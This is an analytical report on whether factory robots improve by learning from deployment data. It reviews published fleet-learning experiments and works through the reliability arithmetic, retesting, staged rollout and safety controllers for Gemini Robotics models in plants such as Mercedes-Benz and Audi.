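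Google was retraining robots on data from their work in its own offices years before the Agile Robots partnership. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes 23 one-armed robots on wheels that served 30 waste stations in three office buildings. Office workers often put waste in the wrong bin, and the robots moved it to the right one. The researchers retrained the model on about a week of new data at a time and sent the new version to the robots. They called this a "data flywheel", much as Agile Robots does now.

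Most of the data came from another 20 robots that practiced in "robot classrooms", where staff filled the waste stations and reshuffled them several times a day. The classroom robots made 540,000 attempts in four months. The office robots made 32,500 over the whole project, about 6% of the total, because they had to wait for people to throw something away. The pandemic left them with even less to sort.

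Real-world data clearly improved sorting. On nine test scenes copied from the offices, a model trained only in simulation sorted 67% of the misplaced objects, while the final model sorted 84%. On three scenes with objects the robots had never handled, the largest gain came from the second half of the real data, so performance had not leveled off after 9,527 robot-hours. But the researchers varied the total amount of real data, not the share from offices, so the separate effect of the office data is unknown.

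The results from the offices themselves are less encouraging:

| Period | Visits to waste stations | Reduction in misplaced waste, by weight |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 51 | 52% |
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 15 | 53% |
| May to August 2022 | 277 | 39% |

The figure fell when people returned to the offices and the waste became more varied. The robots had to deal with overflowing bins, spilled liquids and packaging too large for their grippers. Their skills may still have improved, since the later work was harder, but the table can't show whether they did.

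The building made little difference to the robots' success rate. When the researchers set up the same kind of scene in both places, the robots succeeded 92.7% of the time in the classrooms and 93% in the offices. This suggests a factory robot would work better in a new hall than with new parts.

The offices may have been most useful for identifying what the robots should practice. Herzog and colleagues rebuilt common office scenes in the classrooms, where the robots could practice them repeatedly. Agile Robots and DeepMind could similarly use factories to identify what to practice and a laboratory to practice it. Herzog and colleagues list their heavy reliance on the classrooms as a limitation.

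The robots came from Everyday Robots, an Alphabet company. Alphabet closed it as a separate unit in early 2023 and moved part of the team into Google's research division. Karol Hausman, Sergey Levine and Yao Lu, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on π∗0.6 at Physical Intelligence.

### Boxes, espresso and laundry

The π∗0.6 experiments give stronger evidence that practice improves a model that has already learned from demonstrations. After Amin and colleagues had two-armed robots practice with RECAP, the number of tasks completed successfully per hour more than doubled for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, and the failure rate fell by about half.

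Box assembly is the closest of their tasks to factory work. The robot had ten minutes to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, attach a label and place the box in a crate. The first round of practice raised the success rate but lowered throughput. After the second round, throughput was about twice its starting level, and the robot succeeded about 90% of the time at both folding and labeling. Most remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

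A manufacturer that measured only output after the first round might have abandoned the project. Each round took 960 attempts, or 160 robot-hours if every attempt lasted the full ten minutes. That is a small amount of data for a factory fleet, though a customer would have to accept slower robots in the meantime.

The success rate for folding laundry leveled off sooner. Four robots folded T-shirts and shorts without human corrections, making 300 attempts in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly made the robots faster. Throughput rose by 50% over the two rounds.

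Practice also mostly removed one specific fault. The researchers laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time, without corrections or new demonstrations. A factory might use the same approach on a robot that keeps placing brackets upside down, if someone has noticed the fault and can recreate it.

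These gains depended on the training method as well as the data. When the researchers trained on the same laundry data with two other reinforcement learning methods, throughput was far lower than with RECAP. They did not test whether an equal number of new demonstrations would have worked as well as practice.

There is less evidence from new sites. The robots folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and made espresso for 13 hours straight. These demonstrations show that the robots can work for long periods, but there was no comparison to show how much of that endurance came from practice. People still judged the attempts, corrected some of them and reset the scene.

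### A robot that read library shelves

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that collected nearly all of its training data while doing a useful job in a Stanford library. The robot was a Franka FR3 arm, made by a subsidiary of Agile Robots, on a wheeled base. It photographed shelves of mostly Chinese, Japanese and Korean books, and a vision-language model read the titles and call numbers.

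The robot worked four hours a day for ten days and scanned 2,103 shelves. Librarians estimated that this saved them 18.7 hours. People had to step in 26 times, for less than five minutes each time. Twelve of those interventions came on one day, in a section with unusually low shelves that may have disrupted the robot's navigation.

The researchers relied on the library catalog for most of the labeling. Software compared the model's readings with the books that belonged in each section and kept the 5,019 of 8,232 images whose readings matched well enough. Training on these images raised the model's accuracy at identifying books from 32.0% to 71.8% on 71 test images that the researchers had labeled by hand.

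The model's accuracy at reading difficult text from outside the library also rose, from 24.8% to 46.6% in English and from 30.8% to 38.0% in Chinese. This is good evidence that training on data from one workplace can improve a model's performance elsewhere.

Most of the improvement came from the first hour and a half of scanning, or about 1,350 images. The remaining images added little, possibly because the filter discarded images the model had read badly, so the hardest books seldom reached the training set. Grannen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a factory that kept only its robots' successes could have the same problem.

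The arm moved the camera through a fixed set of heights, so its control involved no learning. The result is therefore more relevant to DeepMind's ER model than to its VLA. A manufacturer's parts list could serve as the catalog, specifying for the software which brackets should appear in each kit.

### AGIBOT's robot fleets

AGIBOT has run some of the largest published experiments on learning from a fleet. In their four-hour experiment with 16 robots, Wang and colleagues collected about 60 robot-hours of new data. Four of the eight tasks involved restocking a shop. The other four were longer: making tea, juice and cocktails, and packing shoes. The researchers scored each task from 0 to 1:

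| Training | Shop tasks | Longer tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| With successful attempts and human corrections (HG-DAgger) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, adapted to several tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| The researchers' method, existing data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| The researchers' method, with new fleet data | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Comparing the last two rows gives the fairest measure of what the deployment added. The model in the fourth row had already been trained on demonstrations, earlier robot attempts and recordings of people deliberately exploring failures. Another 60 hours of robot work raised its score on the longer tasks from 0.79 to 0.91. Scores on the shop tasks had little room to improve.

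As with RECAP, the results depended on the method as well as the data. HG-DAgger had the same four hours with the fleet but gained much less. On the tea task it scored 0.60, slightly below the 0.64 the model had reached from demonstrations alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that operators' corrections were inconsistent and covered too few situations.

The score of 0.91 on the longer tasks reflects points earned on individual steps, not the share of tasks the robots finished. Each task had five to eight steps, and a step could earn half a point if the robot needed a second try. A robot with a 91% chance of full marks on each of six steps would get full marks on all six only 57% of the time.

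Adding robots can speed up learning. *SOP* (2026) compared training with one, two and four robots and measured how long each group took to reach an 80% success rate. The time fell roughly in proportion to the number of robots. The larger groups also reached higher final success rates, probably because a model trained on a single robot picks up the quirks of that robot's station.

### The 96-robot experiment

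A later AGIBOT project used fleets of up to 96 robots and cut failures on most of its tasks by well over half. For *Learning from Fleet Experience*, researchers from AGIBOT, Tsinghua University and Infinigence AI trained a separate model for each of five tasks. They began with demonstrations and human corrections, which raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%. They then raised it to 97.3% by letting the robots learn from their own successful attempts, using the failures to choose which successes to copy most often.

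| Task | Robots in the fleet | Failures before learning from own attempts | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting away a phone | 16 | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 20.8% | 1.7% |

Each percentage comes from 120 trials, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. In the flower result, failures fell from two to one. The phone-box robot failed twice, so its true failure rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 6%.

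The improvement carried over to other robots of the same model. All the tests used two robots that had supplied no training data, so the improvement did not come just from adjusting to the flaws of particular arms. The researchers didn't test other makers' robots, and they name broader tasks and longer deployments as future work.

The robots also did better than the people who operated them remotely. The trained model packed the phone box successfully 98.3% of the time, compared with 75% for six teleoperators. Copying demonstrations may limit a robot to roughly its teachers' level. But remote control is an awkward way to handle small parts, so a worker packing the box by hand would be a much tougher comparison.

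The phone-box fleet worked from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour's break and completed 9,834 attempts. Faults such as lost network connections and broken sensors took up only 1.3% of its 660 robot-hours. People gave no demonstrations or corrections at this stage, but they judged the attempts and reset the scene. If judging and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, they would require 82 hours of labor for that day. A production line could take over some of this work, since it already brings the next part to the robot and often checks the result.

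### When training made the robots worse

The same project produced some of the clearest evidence that learning from deployed robots can also make them less reliable. With 16 robots, the full method raised success on the phone-box task from 79.2% to 86.7%, but copying all the successful attempts equally lowered it to 64.2%. The fleet size and other settings were the same, so the choice of which successes to copy determined whether the robots improved or got worse.

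The researchers did not establish why the simpler method failed so badly, but most successes may be smooth attempts that offer little practice at the difficult moments. Their result is still a strong reason not to feed every successful factory cycle back into the model.

With eight robots, even the full method made the models for stool assembly and phone packing worse. The researchers suspect that eight robots didn't produce enough varied successes to match all the ways the model failed. On the phone-box task, the success rate rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also had six times as much robot time. The experiment therefore can't show whether the number of robots or the amount of data made the difference.

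Agile Robots will probably begin with a handful of robots at each site, so its first round of factory data could make the model worse, even if data from a larger fleet would later improve it.

Human corrections also did not always help. On the three hardest tasks, a model trained on corrections from a single robot could do worse than one trained on demonstrations alone. Adding robots helped at first, but adding more made little difference on the charging and phone-box tasks and lowered success on the stool task. This may be because a few operators could not watch so many robots closely enough to correct them well.

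The team also ran its own version of RECAP on the phone-box task. After one round, the success rate was 75.0%, slightly below the starting point. Amin and colleagues saw their large gain in box throughput only after a second round, so one round may not have been a fair test of the method.

### Forgetting older skills

Training on new tasks can make a model worse at tasks it has already learned. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) studied VLAs trained on one real-world task after another. Models that simply continued training on each new set of demonstrations severely forgot earlier tasks. A better training procedure prevented this across a sequence of ten varied tasks.

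Other researchers are more optimistic. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that these models (VLAs) resist forgetting old skills as they learn new ones, and *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) presents VLAs as natural continual learners when they train with reinforcement learning. The studies may disagree partly because they used different tasks. The researchers who found severe forgetting argue that earlier tests used tasks so similar that a model could keep its old skills just by practicing the new ones.

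A factory robot could face either situation. It should forget little when it moves from one bracket to a slightly longer one, but moving from brackets to flexible cables and then to boxes is closer to the harder test.

General knowledge can decline even more than performance on old tasks. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) took a model that could answer questions about images and trained it only on robot movements. Its score on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects appear in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing yes or no at random would normally give around 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary image questions did not prevent the decline.

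A model that fails such a test can still move a robot well, but heavy training on one factory task could make DeepMind's VLA lose some of the general knowledge it gets from Gemini. DeepMind limits this loss by using a separate ER model for planning, which doesn't change when the VLA is trained on brackets.

Like Amin and colleagues, Grannen and colleagues retrained the original model on all their data each time. This takes more computation as the data accumulates, but it keeps old tasks in the training set.

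### Production lines and warehouses

Robots have learned tasks for real production lines, but those trials provide more evidence about getting a robot started than about improvement over months of work. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes robots on a live electric-motor line at Neuromeka's factory in Pohang, South Korea. The robots picked up, inserted and soldered parts with no fence separating them from the workers. The researchers needed less than 20 minutes of real-world data for each task. For the controllers that learned by imitation, that data included corrections collected where the first version had failed.

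The production run tested the finished system. The researchers measured its output, its speed against three experienced workers and the share of products that passed inspection. Their success with so little data weakens the argument that industrial robots need data from a huge fleet before they can do useful work. The run doesn't show whether several more months on the line would have made the robots more reliable.

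A packaging project with Siemens needed far more recordings. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how researchers had about two weeks on a factory floor to teach a robot to handle bags. They collected data in three rounds. The last had 1,401 recordings, with bags piled as densely and untidily as in normal production. They added 242 recordings of the robot recovering from problems such as failed grasps and picking up several bags at once.

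The researchers required at least 70% success before moving to the next round. A robot at that level fails up to three times in ten, so it would need close supervision on a working line. The team collected this data deliberately on site, so the project is better evidence for training with a factory's real parts and clutter than for learning from paid work.

Human supervision can keep output high while a robot is still learning. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator watched every attempt and took over when the model failed. Together, the robot and operator completed 98% of 1,009 attempts at three real tasks, including threading a nut, and at least 90% in every round. The human share of the work generally shrank as the model learned.

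That could solve the cold-start problem for a customer, but only with a full-time operator. The 98% is the combined success rate of the person and robot, and the robot's own rate was much lower at first.

Tests on warehouse robots have been far larger. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) covers more than two million picks in Amazon test cells similar to the ones where its Robin robots work. A learned model adjusted where the robot gripped each package and which suction cups it used. The model had 20% fewer failed picks than a system that chose picks with hand-written rules.

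A 20% reduction in failures is small compared with AGIBOT's results, but the measurement is much more reliable because it comes from two million picks rather than 120 trials. A robot that previously failed on 5% of packages would now fail on 4%. However, the comparison is between a learned method and a rule-based one, so it doesn't show how much a model improves by working longer.

Learning also doesn't reduce all kinds of failure equally. In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), researchers ran about 17,000 picks in a week and estimated that their model could reduce mispicks by 38% but multi-item picks by only 2%. An item left in its container causes little trouble because the robot can try again. A person may have to fetch a dropped item, and an extra item causes errors later in the process. A single success rate can hide which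 of these failures a robot has learned to avoid.

### What carries over to force-sensitive industrial arms

Some of these results should apply to arms like the Diana 7. Robots improved with practice at several tasks that involve contact, including plugging a charger into a power strip, where failures fell from 40% to 2.5%. The 96-robot project's models used camera images and joint positions, and no separate force reading is listed among their inputs. Learning from a robot's own attempts can therefore help with at least some assembly work before a developer works out how to use force data.

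Assembly with tighter tolerances may be harder. Robots placing and tightening screws on a stool still failed 6.7% of the time, the highest final failure rate of the five tasks, even though the task used twice as many robots as the charging task. A power strip also tolerates more misalignment than many industrial connectors.

The warnings about small fleets and careless data selection should also carry over, since neither depends much on the type of arm. Early leveling off should carry over too, because industrial parts vary less than laundry or office waste. A robot may learn the common cases even sooner and then go a long time without encountering anything new.

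Gains this large probably won't carry over to factories. The largest improvements by AGIBOT's robots started from success rates of 60% to 86%, and a scripted arm in a well-designed cell is usually far more reliable than that. None of these experiments shows a model going from one failure in 100 to one in 1,000 by learning from deployment, and 120 trials are too few to measure such a change.

Contact forces also change faster than many of these systems can respond. In the 96-robot project, the models ran on remote servers, and most messages carrying movement commands took 200 to 250 milliseconds, including any wait for the model. A connector can snap into place or jam faster than that. An industrial arm's own controller would have to handle the immediate response, while the VLA decides where to move and when to push.

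The older Google data would help little with pushing. The waste-sorting robots stopped whenever the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram object, and many connectors need more force than that. The library's Franka arm only carried a camera. Agile Robots' force sensors might let a model learn insertion from fewer attempts, or catch bad insertions that a camera misses, but these experiments did not compare training with and without force readings.

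## How reliable must a factory robot be, and how is each new model checked?

A robot that completes 120 cycles an hour must succeed about 99.9% of the time to fail only once in an eight-hour shift. The only factory success rate DeepMind appears to have published for a Gemini Robotics model is 96%, which was achieved on Apptronik's humanoid rather than an Agile Robots machine. At 120 cycles an hour, that rate would mean about 38 failures a shift. Each round of the data loop also replaces the model, so the plant has to measure the robot's failure rate again.

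### What a plant measures

Laboratories usually report the share of attempts that succeeded. A plant manager needs more than that:

- **Success per cycle** is the share of cycles that end with the right part in the right place, without human help.
- **Interventions per hour** is how often a person has to take over, correct or reset the robot.
- **Time between stoppages** is how long the robot runs, on average, before it stops and waits.
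- **Cycle time** is how long one repetition takes, compared with what the line allows.

In *Where autonomy works*, the research group Epoch AI judges robots' progress by a similar set of measures: success rate and types of failure, speed relative to a human, cost, and how well a robot copes with new places and objects.

A dropped bracket can affect any of these measures, depending on what happens next. If the robot detects the drop and picks the bracket up again, the cycle takes a few seconds longer. If it detects the drop but can't reach the bracket, someone has to walk over. If it doesn't detect the drop, the cycle looks successful until a part turns out to be missing at the next station. A car kit may need one of each component, each in its own compartment, and Apptronik warns on its kitting page that mistakes can disrupt assembly, slow production or lead to costly rework.

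Checking each kit reduces the number of bad kits that reach the line but adds work. Suppose a robot fails 38 times in a 960-cycle shift, and a camera check catches 95% of those failures. About two bad kits still reach the line. If the check also rejects 1% of the good kits, someone has to inspect about nine of those as well.

Retries help if failures are independent. A robot that succeeds on 96% of attempts and always gets a second try would then fail only 0.16% of the time, or about 1.5 times a shift. But some causes of failure persist on the second try, such as two brackets stuck together. If a quarter of the first-try failures have such a cause, the robot still fails 11 times a shift.

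### How much failure a plant can tolerate

Published reliability targets for AI-controlled robot cells are hard to find, probably because plants agree them privately with their suppliers. The arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a plant would want. This table assumes 120 cycles an hour, eight hours of running time, and two minutes of a worker's time for each failure:

| Success per cycle | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Worker's time per shift |
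|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 38 | 12.5 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 99% | 10 | 50 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 83 hours | 12 seconds |

One person could look after at most six robots at 96% reliability and at most 25 at 99%, where the labor saving starts to look substantial.

Many plants track overall equipment effectiveness, which multiplies availability (the share of planned time the machine runs), performance (its speed against the planned speed) and quality (the share of good output). Seiichi Nakajima, who developed the measure in Japan, suggested general targets of 90% for availability, 95% for performance and 99% for quality, or about 85% overall.

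The 96% robot could reach that total. If it works at full speed and waits two minutes for help after each failure, it runs 86% of the time. With the camera check, about 99.8% of its kits are good, so its total is also 86%, but someone has to spend over an hour a shift helping it. Slower cycles would lower the total more. If each cycle took 36 seconds instead of 30, the total would fall to about 73%.

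How reliable a robot must be also depends on where it works in the plant. If a stop at any station halts the whole line, ten stations that each run 86% of the time would keep the line running only about 23% of the time. At 99.9% success per cycle, the line would run about 96% of the time. Kitting tolerates stops better because it usually happens beside the line, and a few finished kits in reserve can cover a short stop. This is another reason to expect humanoids to start with kitting.

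Failures also come from things other than the model. Magnus Hanses, a project manager at the German applied research institute Fraunhofer IFF, calls the reliability of the complete system the decisive factor in whether automation pays. The institute's *ADAPT Research Project* is about picking from bins, and one of its main problems is packaging, such as the plastic film that often lines a bin. A robot controlled by a VLA could grip every visible bracket and still stop because film had slid over the rest.

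### Gemini Robotics scores in the laboratory

DeepMind's published laboratory scores are well below 99.9%. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives these results for the July 2026 model:

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |
| Franka Duo | Kitting varied tools | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
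| Apollo, five-fingered hands | Unscrewing a bulb | 92% |
| Apollo | Tying a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo | Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo | Screwing in a bulb | 36% |
| Apollo | Using a dustpan | 32% |

At 120 cycles an hour, a robot that matched the kitting score would fail 25 times an hour. Precise insertion went better than picking things up, probably because the pick-and-place test was general and so more varied, while an insertion test can use a small set of known parts. That is encouraging for Agile Robots, whose arms do the same few jobs all day.

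The hands did much worse than the grippers, except on the unscrewing task. Humanoid Guide sees in the results a widening gap between grippers, which work reliably, and humanlike hands, which are still fragile. An Agile Robots customer who cares mainly about reliability might therefore do better with an arm and a gripper than with an Agile ONE, at least for jobs a gripper can do.

The November model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, improved on this. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported that success rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, depending on the type of task, while the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. A Chinese technology outlet published some of the scores in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026):

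| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brushing litter into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The 30% to 100% increase is relative, so a rise from 40% to 80% counts as 100%. All seven tasks in the table improved by more than 100%, with the cup task improving least, at 159%. DeepMind's range presumably describes averages over groups of tasks, and these seven are probably among the tasks that improved most.

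Relative gain in success rate is a poor measure for a factory. A robot that already succeeds 96% of the time can improve by at most about 4% on this measure. Cutting its failures tenfold, from 4% to 0.4%, would be a huge improvement for the plant but would count as a gain of less than 4%. Failures per thousand cycles would be a more useful measure.

The July and November scores can't be read as a trend either. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% on a dustpan task with Apollo's hands in July, but the earlier model scored zero on the November dustpan task. The tasks, the robots or the models used for comparison must have differed.

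### The Mercedes-Benz trials

DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested the November model at car plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot took loose metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed each in the matching container. It succeeded 96% of the time. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

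This is the best available evidence on Gemini models in factories, because the parts, bins and production lines were real. But 凤凰网 and 宋 report that DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or the line's cycle time. The number of human interventions doesn't seem to be public either. 凤凰网 describes the robot as working autonomously, which suggests nobody steered it, but someone may have picked up dropped brackets or straightened a bin.

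It is also unclear what DeepMind counted as one success. If a kit holds ten brackets, a 96% success rate per bracket would mean that only about 66% of kits were complete, while a 96% rate per kit would mean that the robot placed about 99.6% of brackets correctly.

The order of the brackets also matters. A missing bracket leaves a visible gap, but if the robot skips one and carries on, every later bracket could end up in the container for the wrong car.

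Testing a robot over more attempts gives a more precise estimate of its success rate. If it succeeds in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 99%. If it succeeds in 960 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 95% and 97%.

An online commenter quoted by 智东西 objected that on an assembly line the remaining 4% is what counts. That is fair, but how much it counts depends on the kind of failure. If all 38 failures were brackets dropped back into the bin, the shift would lose a few minutes, whereas each wrong bracket delivered unnoticed could hold up the line. The news reports on the trial do not break the failures down by type.

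In July, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, told reporters that true dexterity remained a distant goal and that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes, according to The Next Web. For example, a worker who finds two oily brackets stuck together will check for this from then on, but a robot may not learn to do so until the next version of its model.

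Agile Robots has a similar trial. Christa (2026) reports in *Agile Robots testet mobile Humanoide bei Audi* that the company's mobile humanoids are to sort parts for assembly at Audi's plant in Ingolstadt. A success rate from that trial would be much more relevant to the partnership than the one from Mercedes-Benz, particularly if the robots run Gemini, but none appears to be public.

Customers may plan a larger order before a robot reaches 99.9%. In November 2026 the logistics company GXO and Apptronik agreed on a plan for up to 1,000 Apollo robots in warehouses over four years, subject to successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO would get the robots as a service instead of buying them. Such a contract gives the supplier a strong reason to keep improving the model and, depending on its terms, can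 leave the supplier with much of the cost of poor reliability.

### How many cycles a test needs

Showing that a robot rarely fails takes far more cycles than showing that it usually works. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of completing n cycles in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the tester needs a run so long that a robot failing at rate p would get through it only 5% of the time:

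(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

For a failure rate of one in 1,000, n is about 3,000 cycles, or 25 hours at 120 cycles an hour. A single failure during the test makes it longer:

| Failures during the test | Cycles needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Hours at 120 cycles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 25 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 52.5 |

A perfect score on a short test can overstate how reliable a robot is. If the 100% score for serving pastries came from 20 attempts, the robot could still be failing almost 14% of the time.

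Robots that beat the target can also fail the test. One that fails once in 2,000 cycles on average has half the target failure rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cycles without a failure. The manufacturer therefore has to allow for a longer test or a much better robot.

All of this assumes that the test cycles resemble the robot's later work. Twenty-five hours is less than two days at a plant that runs 16 hours a day. A robot might pass the test using only brackets from one clean batch, then have to handle oily ones the following week. Ten robots could finish the test in an afternoon, but only with the parts available that afternoon. It would be better to spread the 3,000 cycles over several weeks, shifts and suppliers, even though the arithmetic doesn't require it.

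### Why a retrained model has to be tested again

An engineer who edits a conventional robot program can usually tell which movements the edit affects. If only the position of the tray has changed, the grip at the bin stays the same. Training a VLA can change millions of parameters at once, so an update meant for the tray may also alter the grip at the bin or, as the research on forgetting suggests, an unrelated job at another plant.

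So the old version's record doesn't simply apply to the new one. Suppose version A has failed 1,000 times in a million cycles, and engineers train version B on those failures. B may well be better, and A's record gives some reason to expect good results because B started from A or from the same base model. But B hasn't run yet, and engineers can't quantify its failure rate without testing it.

Checking that B is no worse than A takes more testing than checking either against a target. A tester would need about 23,500 cycles with each version, or 196 hours apiece, to have an 80% chance of noticing that failures had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the failure rate started at 4%, about 550 cycles with each version, or less than five hours apiece, would give the same chance of noticing a doubling. Testing takes longer as the robots improve, which is also when updates start to make smaller differences.

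The number of tasks multiplies the work. A model that does 20 jobs needs 3,000 clean cycles for each, or 500 robot-hours in total.

How often the partners release a new model also limits what anyone can learn about each version. A robot that works 16 hours a day, five days a week, completes 9,600 cycles in a week. With weekly releases, a week without failures shows only that the version fails less than once in about 3,200 cycles. With monthly releases, the same robot could complete around 40,000 cycles on each version, enough to show a failure rate below one in 13,000 if none failed. A bigger fleet helps, as long as all its robots run the same version. But very frequent releases on a small fleet would leave little evidence of how reliable each model is.

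### Tests before a model reaches the plant

Simulation is a sensible first test for a new model, and DeepMind already ran over 90% of its test episodes for version 1.5 that way. A simulator can run a retrained model through thousands of cycles overnight without risking real parts. It can also start the old and new versions from the same positions, which makes small differences between them easier to detect than when each version gets different bins.

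DeepMind has since begun using Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general-purpose models, for part of this work. According to 智东西, Argon builds a digital copy of a real scene from images and generates thousands of variations for a robot to practice in. It also analyzes video of failed attempts, proposes causes, and tests possible fixes in simulation and on real robots.

The same approach could turn factory failures into tests. Each time a robot in a plant failed in a new way, engineers would rebuild the scene in simulation and add it to a set of tests that every later model had to pass. Software developers do much the same with bugs. Deployment data would then be valuable even if none of it went into training. The engineers would have to keep some of the recordings out of training. A model that has practiced on a particular tilted bracket will probably pass a test that uses the same one, so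 the engineers would learn little about how it handles other tilted brackets.

Using one model to diagnose a failure, simulate it and evaluate the fix is risky. If Argon attributes a bracket's slip to glare when the cause was oil, it may build a simulation full of glare and report that the new model has solved the problem. A few hundred bench cycles with real oil would expose the mistake. Contact is hard to simulate accurately, so connectors and tight fits need bench tests in any case.

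Engineers can also run a new model at a working station without giving it control, a method often called shadow mode. The old model moves the arm while the new one receives the same camera images and outputs the movements it would make. Engineers then review the moments when the two models' outputs differ. A hundred robots working 16 hours a day would provide 192,000 cycles daily, and if the outputs differed in 1% of them, engineers would have 1,920 cases to review.

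Running a VLA in shadow mode can reveal alarming outputs but can't measure its success rate. Suppose the new model would have closed the gripper a centimetre further to the right. The next image shows the result of the old model's grip, so nobody learns whether the new model's grip would have held. On-policy data is valuable for training for the same reason.

Shadow mode suits the checking part of the ER model's job much better. Checking whether a bracket is in the tray doesn't move anything, so engineers can compare a new version's results with readings from the scale under the tray for as long as they like. A plant could measure how many failures the model misses before relying on it.

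### Staged release and rollback

A new model eventually has to be tested on a real production line. A cautious manufacturer would start with one robot and an operator beside it, then move to a handful, then to the rest of the fleet. If the first robot completed 3,000 cycles without a failure and ten more each did the same, the 33,000 cycles would show a failure rate below about one in 11,000. The ten robots should be at different stations, because otherwise the test would mostly measure reliability at a single station.

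The manufacturer should decide in advance what results would make it stop a rollout. For example, a robot might normally fail about once in a 960-cycle shift, and the manufacturer might return to the old model after four failures in one shift. If the new model were as reliable as the old one, chance alone would trigger this rule about once in 60 shifts. If the new model succeeded only 99% of the time, it would trigger the rule on the first shift almost every time. But if the failure rate had merely doubled, the first shift would have fewer than four failures 87% of the time. A staged release therefore protects against bad updates much better than against slightly worse ones. Small declines can accumulate over several releases unless someone keeps comparing the latest model with a much older one.

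Rolling back to the previous model is simple if the robot still has it stored and the rest of the system still works with it. If engineers tested the VLA and the ER model as a pair, they need to roll back both together. For example, a new VLA may finish a movement in a slightly different position, which an ER model tested with the old VLA may misjudge.

Rolling back to the previous model doesn't fix the kits the robot has already filled. If the robot spent a shift putting brackets in upside down under the new model, someone has to find those kits, so the plant should record which model version filled each one. DeepMind could use the same record to match each failure to the version that produced it. The recordings are much less useful for training without that information.

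### Safety controllers beneath the model

Manufacturers put a separate safety system beneath the AI model to protect people, because the model's success rate may be good enough for handling parts but not for preventing injuries. A plant may accept a robot that drops one bracket in 1,000, but not one that hits one person in 1,000.

In a typical cell, a laser scanner monitors the floor around the robot and signals a safety controller when someone comes too close. The controller then slows or stops the robot, regardless of the movement the model has commanded. Other safety functions limit the arm's speed, its force and the space it can move in. These parts are simple enough, compared with a VLA, that engineers can list the ways each one might fail and add a second channel that takes over or stops the machine if the first fails.

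Testing alone could never give a VLA the same standing. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines performance level d, which is common in robotics. A function at that level must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing would take about three million hours without such a failure. A fleet of 100 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would need seven and a half years, and the testing would have to start over whenever the model was retrained.

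DeepMind's own safety features work above this layer. It designed its models to stop work when they detect people entering the robot's operating area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that "this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". According to The Next Web, ER 2 waits until the area is clear before it resumes. In Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind added a mechanism that adjusts the robot's movements during a task to avoid nearby hazards. 智东西 reports that the rate of safely completed tasks rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people.

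Those features are still useful because a robot that steers around a person's arm is less likely to trigger the safety system, and the plant has to count every safety stop as a stoppage. A model that makes the robot stop too readily could cost the plant nearly as much as one that makes it drop things.

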